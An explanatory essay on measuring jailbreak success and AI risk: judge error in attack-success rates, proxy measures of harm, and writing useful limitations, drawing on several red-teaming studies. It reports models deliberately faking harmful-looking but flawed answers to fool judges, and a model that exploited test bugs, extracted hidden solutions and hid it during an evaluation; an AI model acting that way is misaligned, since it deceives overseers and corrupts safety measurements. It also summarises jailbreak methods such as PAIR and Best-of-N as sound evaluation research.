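Researchers noticed judge errors in jailbreak studies early on, and Chouldechova and colleagues recount several cases. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that their judge misjudged responses that contained only a technical marker, such as an end-of-text marker, and filtered those responses out. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noted that their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable.

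*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses and reported both false positive and false negative rates. Those are the right rates to report, but 100 labels are too few to estimate them precisely. If half of the responses were real successes and a judge identified 45 of those 50, the 95% interval for its TPR would run from about 79% to 96%.

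Later work tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same when the responses change. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the responses could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause errors.

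### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) concluded that judges used to score attacks perform on average only slightly better than chance. It argued that developers validate judges on ordinary outputs, whereas attacks distort the outputs, models differ in style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

They randomly chose 100 of the 400 requests in the *HarmBench* test set and sent them to four open models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B). They sampled responses to the plain requests repeatedly and also ran four attacks that rely on a judge to different degrees. In the default configuration, GCG and PAIR ran without judge feedback, while GCG-REINFORCE used a judge's scores to guide its search. Best-of-N (BoN) made up to 10,000 attempts per request and kept the response that a judge scored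 as most harmful.

People rated responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful, so partial compliance was enough. The content did not have to be correct. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and obtained 4,272 labels through a commercial service, whose workers first had to pass a quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels on whether the response was harmful.

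They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the *HarmBench* classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to the plain requests, the *HarmBench* classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

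A badly chosen threshold could produce such results even if the judge's scores were informative. To test for this, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made the judge reliable.

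The errors also affected the ranking of attacks. In the comparison that the researchers feature, BoN had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after they multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. BoN's many attempts could explain this change, since each attempt is another opportunity for a false success. If each harmless response had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being marked as a success, 10,000 such responses would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

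### What the coin-flip result measures

The headline result depends heavily on how the researchers chose which responses to label. They first ran a judge called StrongREJECT on all outputs and sent only those it marked as harmful to human labellers. They did this to reduce costs, because most attempts produce refusals, heavily hedged answers or irrelevant text, which both people and judges would label safe.

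Keeping only the responses that a judge marked as successes can make a good judge look useless. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 responses, finds all 50 real successes, and wrongly marks 50 of the 950 failures as successes. It is right about 95% of the responses. If researchers keep only the 100 responses it marked, its accuracy on them is 50%, because half are failures. Another judge with similar weaknesses would also do badly on those 100 responses, even if it classified the discarded 900 perfectly.

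The four judges in the study are different from StrongREJECT, which did the filtering, but they may share many of its blind spots. Their accuracies and AUROC values measure how well they separate real from apparent successes among responses that StrongREJECT had already judged successful, not how accurate they are on everything an attack produces. Balancing the two classes makes the test even less like ordinary use, because it removes the natural proportion of successes, on which both accuracy and precision depend.

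According to the human labels, only about 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT marked as harmful were harmful, even under a lenient definition of harm. An ASR counts the marked responses, so this is direct evidence of inflated rates. However, the 22% pools all attacks and models in proportions that partly reflect how responses were chosen for labelling, so it is not the judge's precision for any single attack or model.

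The correction that put BoN last is also incomplete. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT rejected, so the number of real successes it missed is unknown. Multiplying by precision was the only correction available, and the new ranking could be wrong if StrongREJECT missed more successes for some attacks than for others. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several marked responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of marked responses were real successes and the errors were independent, collecting ten instead of one would raise the chance of getting at least one real success from 22% to 92%.

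Schwinn and colleagues describe both the filter and the balancing in their methods. They mention neither in their limitations paragraph, which covers untested defences and the possibility that other attacks or models would behave differently. They mention the filter in an appendix, but only to explain why harmfulness was already high at the start of the attacks. Someone who reads only the abstract and the limitations would not learn that the near-chance accuracy applies to a preselected set of responses.

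Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 6,642 labels, but the list of contributions gives 6,442. The abstract posted by ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also gives 6,642, which matches both the sum of the two labelling sources (2,370 + 4,272) and the sum of harmful and harmless responses (1,437 + 5,205). The text describes the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so the percentages appear to be swapped. The researchers' remark that responses become rarer as the harm rating rises supports this reading. These checks use the paper's totals, not a count of the released labels.

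### Different judges, opposite errors

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reached a different result for one of the same judges. Gao compared the *HarmBench* classifier with three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The comparison used the 596 responses on which *HarmBench* had validated its classifier, each labelled by three people. The ASRs in the table are calculated from Gao's published rates and counts.

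| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | ASR on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The attack success rate (ASR) for the same set of responses ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge, while the human figure is 45%. The classifier marks too many responses as successful attacks, and the general models miss too many. Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This works tolerably for the classifier, whose ASR falls from 53% to 44%, but it would lower Qwen2.5-7B's from 8% to just under 8%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall.

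The *HarmBench* classifier judged 90% of the responses in Gao's study correctly, but only 45% to 58% of two models' responses to plain requests in Schwinn and colleagues' study. Distorted outputs, newer models, the filter, and Gao's use of the classifier developers' validation set may each explain part of the difference. Because the studies differ in all of these ways, comparing them doesn't show how much each one contributes. Labelling a random sample of unfiltered outputs from Schwinn and colleagues' attacks would help separate these effects.

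Gao's results are also weak evidence against language-model judges in general. The three models tested each have at most about seven billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions or test any large commercial model. The advice to prefer a dedicated classifier therefore may not hold for stronger judges.

### Changing the judge in a security scanner

The same problem affects tools that companies use to test their systems. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, an open-source scanner that runs many kinds of attack and reports an ASR for each. Most of its built-in judges are simple rules, such as searches for particular words. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models in 25 attack categories, then scored each one with both Garak's judge and a language model, Grok 4.1.

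The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Erez and colleagues call those 22 categories unstable. Two judges' ASRs can't differ by more than the share of responses they disagree on, but they can differ by less. If each judge marks as successful ten responses that the other rejects, their ASRs are identical. ASRs may also vary by less than the ± 33% that the researchers give as the maximum, because they calculated such margins from the rate of disagreement between Grok and a further model, without allowing for errors that cancel out.

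They used that additional model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier to find out which judge was right. Garak's judges agreed with it on 72% of the responses in the 22 categories, and Grok agreed with it on 89%. The researchers call these figures accuracy, but the figures measure agreement with another language model. If Grok and GPT-5.2 interpret responses similarly, Grok will look better than a rule regardless of which is correct.

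The first author checked the verifier by labelling 200 responses and agreed with it on 93%. The verifier wrongly marked ten responses as successes and missed four real ones. This supports the overall result, since an advantage of 17 points is large compared with a 7% disagreement rate. It is weak evidence about individual categories, because 200 labels spread over 25 categories average eight each. A second annotator from outside the study would have strengthened the check.

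Some of the disagreement may reflect different definitions of success. In the "Misleading" category, Garak's judge agreed with the verifier on only 2% of responses. Careless errors alone would leave more agreement than that, so the judge's rule and the verifier may define success in opposite ways. Correcting for error rates cannot settle which definition is appropriate. Erez and colleagues recognise that a category may have an ambiguous success criterion, and suggest revising or removing it when both judges do poorly.

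### Panels of judges

A majority vote among several judges would cancel many of their mistakes if those mistakes were independent. Erez and colleagues tested a panel of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok 4.1, which had accuracies of 85%, 82% and 89.3% against the verifier. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 88.1% of the time, slightly less than Grok alone. The judges probably tended to fail on the same responses, so the two weaker judges often outvoted Grok without correcting its mistakes.

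Schwinn and colleagues found stronger signs of shared errors. For some requests, their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. When three judges all misclassified a response, the fourth judge's accuracy fell sharply, from 0.54 to 0.17 in one case and from 0.59 to 0.30 in another. The filter probably strengthens this pattern, because every harmless response in the set had already fooled one judge. Even so, agreement among judges cannot replace comparison with human labels. The many false alarms from the MLCommons benchmark's group of judges also support this conclusion.

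Panels are more useful for deciding which responses people should check. Responses that judges disagree on are often ambiguous, and a category with a lot of disagreement may need a clearer criterion. But researchers who label only the disputed responses will miss errors that all the judges share, so the sample should include some responses that the judges agree on.

Schwinn and colleagues also propose ReliableBench, which keeps only the 41 requests with the highest average judge accuracy. On these requests, average accuracy rises to 70% (from 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption). Part of that gain may be luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. An ASR on ReliableBench also covers only attacks on easily judged requests, so it may be of little use for estimating how often attacks succeed on harms that are harder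 to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

### What a paper should report

The most important figures to report are the judge's TPR and FPR, measured on human-labelled responses from the study itself. A published validation of the same judge is a weak substitute, as the contrasting results for the *HarmBench* classifier show. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and each attack. Overall accuracy is not enough, as systems A and B illustrate.

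The labelled sample has to include responses the judge rejected. It can contain a larger share of marked responses than the full set, which saves effort when successes are rare, but the researchers then have to weight the results. Suppose a judge marks 240 of 1,000 responses as successes. People label 100 of the marked responses and find 67 real successes, then label 100 of the other 760 and find 5. The estimated number of real successes is 240 × 0.67 + 760 × 0.05, or about 199, so the success rate is about 20%. The judge marked about 161 of those 199, so its TPR is 81%. Without weighting, the raw counts would give a TPR of 93% (67 of 72) and an FPR of 26% instead of 10%.

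This example also shows why missed successes are hard to measure. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 100 runs from about 2% to 11%, so the judge may have missed anywhere from 16 to 85 successes among the 760 responses. Authors should report these intervals alongside the error rates.

The error rates must also match the way the paper counts successes. If a goal counts as achieved when any of 50 responses succeeds, the judge has 50 chances to raise a false alarm, so the error rates for single responses can't be used in the formula. Researchers can instead have people check all the responses for a sample of goals, or at least verify one response the judge marked as a success for every goal that counts as achieved.

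Human labels also contain errors. Authors should state who labelled the responses, which criterion they applied, how often two labellers agreed, and whether labellers could see the judge's verdict. In the audit of recommendation systems, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have biased the labels towards it.

Authors should then report the raw ASR and the corrected rate side by side, name the correction, and give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Fiedler adds that they should state whether they measured the error rates separately for each model, report the gap between TPR and FPR, and weaken their claims when that gap is small or differs between models.

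A study with four models and three attacks would need 2,400 labels to check 200 responses for each combination, about as many as Schwinn and colleagues labelled themselves. Researchers who cannot label that many can concentrate on the combinations behind their main claim. If a paper claims that a new attack beats the best existing one on a particular model, 200 labels for each of those two attacks on that model test the claim better than the same 400 spread across the whole results table.

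## When the measured quantity stands in for harm or safety

Even a judge that never makes a mistake measures only what its success criterion describes. If the criterion is "the model did not refuse", the judge counts non-refusals correctly, but a claim about harm needs a further argument that non-refusal and harm go together. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement error, which is the difference between the observed attack success rate (ASR) and the estimand, from a "conceptual gap" between the estimand and the idea it should capture, such as safety. Correcting for a judge's false positives reduces measurement error but does not narrow the conceptual gap.

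Researchers rarely measure harm itself, since that would require someone to act on a model's answer. They measure proxies instead, and some overstate the danger while others understate it.

### Refusal and compliance

Most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, although Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this. Counting non-refusals tends to overstate harm, because a response without a refusal may be empty, irrelevant or wrong. A perfect refusal rate can also overstate safety, because a model that refuses every request in a test set may still give dangerous help when a request looks innocent.

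*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) was an early attempt to measure the first problem. Souly and colleagues had tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The published example, which was cut short, appeared to begin instructions for making a bomb. The full responses they obtained contained no usable information about explosives.

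They then had five people rate how far each jailbreak attempt had succeeded, based on 1,361 responses, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They compared the median ratings with the scores of nine automated judges, four of which appear below. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse.

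| Judge | What it looks for | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | No refusal phrase | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation service | Content the service flags | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| *HarmBench* classifier | The harmful behaviour requested | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | A specific and convincing answer | +0.012 | 0.846 |

String matching overstated success by almost half the scale. Its negative correlation with human ratings is a more serious problem for comparing attacks, because the attacks that people rated as more effective tended to receive lower scores. The moderation service understated success. One likely reason is that a useful answer to a harmful request can be polite and contain nothing offensive.

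StrongREJECT combines a verdict on refusal with two ratings of quality:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that neither refuses nor offers anything specific or convincing therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason why non-refusal is a poor proxy. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its safety behaviour. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any difference between jailbreaks had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The researchers saw the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. An attack can therefore raise its ASR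 while making the model less able to help.

### Compliant answers that are wrong

An answer can be specific and convincing but false. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) introduced a dataset for testing whether evaluators recognise jailbreak responses that the model made up. *A Coin Flip for Safety* credits this line of work, including a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, with showing that judges react more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge, and that a large fraction of apparent successes were invented or useless in practice.

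Checking whether a harmful answer is correct usually takes an expert, and sometimes an experiment too dangerous to run. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They took mathematics problems and multiple-choice biosecurity questions, and made models refuse them through instructions or further training. For a third version, they reworded mathematics problems to look like they were about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered a commercial model's existing safety training. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers.

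The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses under attack:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the answers obtained by the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures the quality of the answers and not how often the attack gets one. (One passage in the paper defines a successful jailbreak as a correct answer, which would make the tax meaningless. The formulas count any response other than a refusal.)

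The largest loss came from PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the request. Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems before the attack and about 8% under it. The results section reports this as a 91% loss of accuracy, and the abstract as up to 92%. TAP, a related attack that Nikolić and colleagues told to preserve the core of each question, also caused one of the largest losses on these problems, which is evidence against the explanation that rewriting simply changed the questions. Making the model refuse mathematics had not damaged its ability either, since adding an instruction to answer restored its full accuracy.

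An attack's success rate gave little indication of its jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Suppose that one attack gets answers to 95 of 100 questions and 10% of those answers are right, while another gets 50 answers and 90% are right. The first attack leads by 95 to 50 on compliance but trails by about 10 to 45 on correct answers. PAIR shows how much the choice of proxy matters. Souly and colleagues named it among the attacks posing the most serious threats, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it reduced mathematical accuracy the most. The tasks and models differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a convincing wrong answer would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

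The results in *The Jailbreak Tax* are more mixed than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes a "consistent drop" in usefulness, which could lead someone who read nothing else to conclude that jailbroken answers are generally poor. Showing the model many examples of compliance largely preserved accuracy, as did retraining it to answer. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusals came from its own safety training, PAIR and TAP obtained answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

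Mathematics is also a proxy for harmful advice, and it is hard to say in which direction it errs. One slip makes the answer to a sum wrong, whereas instructions with one mistake may still help someone. The multiple-choice questions have a different problem, which is that a model can get 25% of them right by guessing among the four options. Even complete guessing would therefore reduce Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 79.2% to 25%, a relative drop of only about 68%. A tax of 60% would be severe on those questions but less so on the mathematics problems, where guessing almost never works.

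### Deliberately bad answers

A wrong answer may also be intentional. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 80 models on clearly harmful requests. They told each model it could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with a fake answer, and supplied an example of each. Some models often faked answers, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. Even models from the same developer differed, with Grok 3 mini faking answers more often than Grok 3.

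In a second experiment, they told the models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed the refusals and gave the rest to eight judges, including StrongREJECT and the *HarmBench* classifier. The judges often scored the fakes as real successes, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original LlamaGuard did best, but the researchers attribute this to its general tendency to miss harmful content.

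These results show that a judge that reads only the response can mistake a fake for real help. They don't show how much faking inflates published ASRs, because the researchers either offered faking as an option or ordered it. The abstract says that models can prefer dishonesty "even when other options are available" but doesn't mention that the researchers offered dishonesty as one of those options. Someone who read only the abstract could easily think the models came up with the idea themselves. There is some evidence that models do fake help on their own. Panfilov and colleagues cite red-team reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of responses that seemed to comply with a jailbreak while staying within policy, which caused errors in automated scoring.

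Experts also did not check that the fakes were harmless. A deliberately spoiled answer may still include correct and useful parts, in which case a judge that marks it as harmful would be partly right. Panfilov and colleagues relied mainly on probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. On three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged over 99% of the fakes and under 5% of ordinary answers to harmless questions. The harmful subject matter could partly explain that difference. A stricter test used mathematics problems with harmful wording, so honest and dishonest answers had the same subject and the researchers could verify which were wrong. In that test, the probes worked well on the larger models but poorly on the smaller ones. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for most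 commercial systems.

Compliance is still a reasonable measure of whether a model's safeguards failed. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* ignored whether an answer was correct, which makes sense for that purpose. A model that tries to help with an attack and gets it wrong has still failed to refuse, and a more capable successor might get it right. A count of compliant answers becomes a proxy when a paper uses it to claim that an attack makes a model dangerous. Deliberate faking undermines even the claim that safeguards failed, because the model only appears to have complied.

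### Task success in place of dangerous ability

Evaluators also want to know what a model could do if it tried, and they usually infer this from its success on test tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises such results as a "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, records how reliably the model completes each one, and estimates the task length at which it would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

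The procedure failed in June 2026 when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. It also reports that the model cheated at the highest rate recorded for any publicly tested model. METR scored the results in three ways.

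| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | Tasks completed within the rules |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | Success on attempts without cheating |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Tasks passed by any means |

Each rule estimates a different quantity. The usual rule understates the model's ability if the model could have completed some of the tasks honestly but took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability, because a model can find a hidden solution to a day-long programming task without being able to write one. Discarding the attempts could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise complete. Discarding them also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

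The 95% interval for the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours. It excludes the other two estimates, 71 and 270 hours, because it accounts for random error under one scoring rule but not for the choice of rule. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

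Press coverage was unusually good at keeping this caveat, which both Transformer and eWeek put in their headlines. A table of models that listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours without it would be more likely to mislead readers. Transformer notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a ranking that depends entirely on how METR scores cheating.

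Even a robust time horizon would be only indirect evidence of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" capability for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. A single number for coding tasks cannot distinguish between those risks. For an evaluator worried about a model that breaks out of its restrictions, how often it exploited the test environment may be more informative than its score, but the usual rule counts those attempts as ordinary failures.

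### A direct test in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help novices make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare direct test of this claim. The researchers put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

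Participants worked on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Those percentages don't show that the models were useless or a hindrance, because the trial is too imprecise to support either conclusion. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction and a more than twofold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but completion was rarer than that. They calculate that, as a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

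After seeing how few people finished, they combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This analysis uses more of the data, but it was not part of the original plan, and it measures success on single tasks, not on the whole sequence. The clearest sign of a benefit was on the cell-growing task, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

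Together, the results are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large benefit. They are only weak evidence about whether there was a modest benefit, and they are no evidence that the models gave no benefit at all. They also suggest that written tests overstated how much these models helped novices in practice. Participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

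The abstract gives the post-hoc estimate and its interval next to the main result, and the title dates the models, so a careful reader of either is unlikely to be misled on those points. However, the abstract omits the low statistical power and the discussion's warning that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial itself uses a proxy, which could understate or overstate the real risk. More skilled users, or users with newer models, might do better than these participants did. But Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require participants to combine them into one continuous project, all of which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone.

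### An index that a developer's own models score

Developers also publish figures on how much of their own research AI performs, which readers may take as a measure of how close AI is to improving itself without people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers one such figure, which the company reported in June 2026. The share of code that AI writes is a poor proxy for the speed of research. The article says human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project still takes 60% as long, so it is at most 1.67 times as fast.

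In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that comes closer to the quantity of interest. The company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. However, humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A reader who saw only the 26% would probably assume that Claude worked more independently than Anthropic claimed, and would have no reason to suspect that related models made the ratings.

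Self-scoring does not show that the figure is too high. The formula for judge error even rules out the possibility that the figure rose only because the rater wrongly credited Claude at the same rate in both months. If the rater had credited Claude with leading, say, 10% of the work that people led, the February figure could not have been under 1%. But the rater's errors may have changed. A newer model might have done the rating, or Claude's work might have come to resemble leadership more closely without Claude making the important decisions. Suppose that Claude really led 10% of the work in August and that the rater recognised all of it but also miscredited 18% of the rest. The index would be 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.90, or about 26%.

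Only independent ratings of a sample of the same work could distinguish between these possibilities. Outsiders cannot easily provide them because the records behind the index are internal to the company. Other researchers can at least try to reproduce most of the other proxies in this area.

### The case for proxies

Direct measurement is slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour sessions in a secure laboratory to compare two groups, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before the trial ended. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Researchers can repeat such a test on every new model and after every change to a safeguard.

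Some direct measurements would be unethical. Nobody should test bomb instructions by following them, and publishing a set of verified harmful answers would create the danger that the research is meant to prevent. Souly and colleagues therefore chose requests to which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes the test safe to publish, but a perfect score cannot show that a model gives anyone a new ability. Nikolić and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off when they replaced harmful questions with mathematics. To address this, they suggest that developers give researchers access to models without safety training, so that researchers can measure the loss of accuracy on harmful tasks that have checkable answers, such as some in cybersecurity.

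A proxy with a known direction of error can also support a firm conclusion at one end of its range. Counting non-refusals usually overstates harmful help, so a rate of 2% is fairly good evidence that few responses to those requests were harmful, while a rate of 96% shows very little. The rate is only an approximate upper bound, because a search for refusal phrases can also miss harmful responses, as it did for Wan and colleagues. Similarly, a model that cannot answer the questions on a written biology test is unlikely to be much help to a novice in the laboratory, as long as the evaluators made a serious effort to draw out its knowledge and the model was not deliberately underperforming. A high score does not establish that the model would help.

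## How to write a limitation that changes the claim

Authors who rely on an automated judge can add a disclaimer such as "automated judges may be imperfect". This is true of every automated judge, so it gives readers no reason to trust one result less than another. A usable limitation statement has five parts:

1. The source of the error, such as a judge that overlooks harmful help when it follows a warning.
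2. The direction of the error, meaning whether it makes the reported number too high or too low.
3. Its likely size, as a measured value or a range.
4. The claim it affects and, ideally, the claims it leaves intact.
5. The evidence that would settle the matter, such as human labels for a particular set of responses.

Ross and Zaidi proposed a similar process for medical studies, which Smith and colleagues adapted for machine learning. In their process, authors state where in the study the limitation arises, explain its potential impact, describe the alternatives and why they did not choose them, and report what they did to reduce the problem. The five parts divide "impact" into direction, size and affected claim, because authors can easily describe an impact without committing to any of the three.

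The size of the error is often the hardest part to supply. Authors who have not measured it can still calculate the break-even value, which is how large the error would have to be to overturn their claim.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers test a defence against jailbreaks, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 0.42 to 0.26. They compared the judge with human labels on undefended responses and found a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.10. If those rates also hold for defended responses, the correction formula from earlier gives a true success rate of 0.40 without the defence and 0.20 with it. The researchers write in their abstract, "Our defence halves the success rate of jailbreaks."

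However, the defence may change the responses in ways that affect the judge. The model might now open with a warning, or give shorter, less direct help. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a related pattern in the *HarmBench* results, where ASRs fell as models produced longer responses, and suggest that the judge's error rates may vary with length.

The table shows what happens if the judge catches fewer of the real successes on defended responses while its FPR stays at 0.10.

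| TPR on defended responses | True success rate with the defence | Change from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | None |

The break-even value is the TPR at which the true rate with the defence equals the true rate without it:

break-even TPR = FPR + (ASR with defence − FPR) / true rate without defence = 0.10 + 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.50.

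A weak caveat would be:

> Automated judges may be imperfect, so readers should interpret our results with caution.

A strong one would be:

> We measured our judge's error rates only on undefended responses. Our defence often makes the model open with a warning, and the judge may overlook harmful help that follows one. This would make the defence look more effective than it is. If the judge catches 60% of real successes on defended responses instead of 90%, the true success rate falls from 0.40 to 0.32, not to 0.20. If it catches only 50%, the true rate does not fall. This affects our claim that the defence reduces successful attacks, but not our results on harmless requests. Human labels for 200 randomly chosen defended responses would show whether the judge misses more successes on them.

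The abstract should change too, because "halves" is true only if the judge works as well on defended responses as on undefended ones. A better version would be: "Our defence lowers the attack success rate from 0.42 to 0.26 under an automated judge that we validated only on undefended responses. If the judge misses half of the real successes on defended responses, the defence has no effect."

Researchers may not want to publish that second sentence, which is a good reason to collect the labels. If human labelers found 40 real successes among the 200 defended responses, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 15% to 26%, and the researchers could restore their original claim without the caveat. If the labelers found 80, the researchers would have to drop the claim.

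### Statements with missing parts

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks, alone and in combination. In the last paragraph of their limitations section, they write that judge reliability "may bias measured ASR and the resulting defense rankings". They name the source of the error and the claims it affects, but not its direction, its size or what would settle the matter.

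Luo and Han report some of the missing information in an appendix. The judge agreed with their own labels on 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% of responses from defended ones. The two samples are not comparable, so the difference does not show that the judge works better on defended responses. Luo and Han labelled 50 responses from each of ten experiments, and chose four of the ten because the automated labels looked questionable. The published percentages fit 350 undefended and 150 defended responses, so those four experiments were probably all in the undefended group. The accuracy figures also do not show whether the judge's mistakes were mostly misses or false alarms.

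A fuller statement would have strengthened Luo and Han's main result. Their most protective combination reduced the ASR by an average of 97% on two older models. The judge would have to miss nearly every real success on defended responses for that combination to have no effect, which is implausible. Judge error could much more easily change the rankings. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two of the recommended combinations reduced the ASR by 96.3% and 96.1%, and a tiny difference in judge error could reverse their order. Luo and Han could have told readers that judge error threatens close rankings but not the overall benefit.

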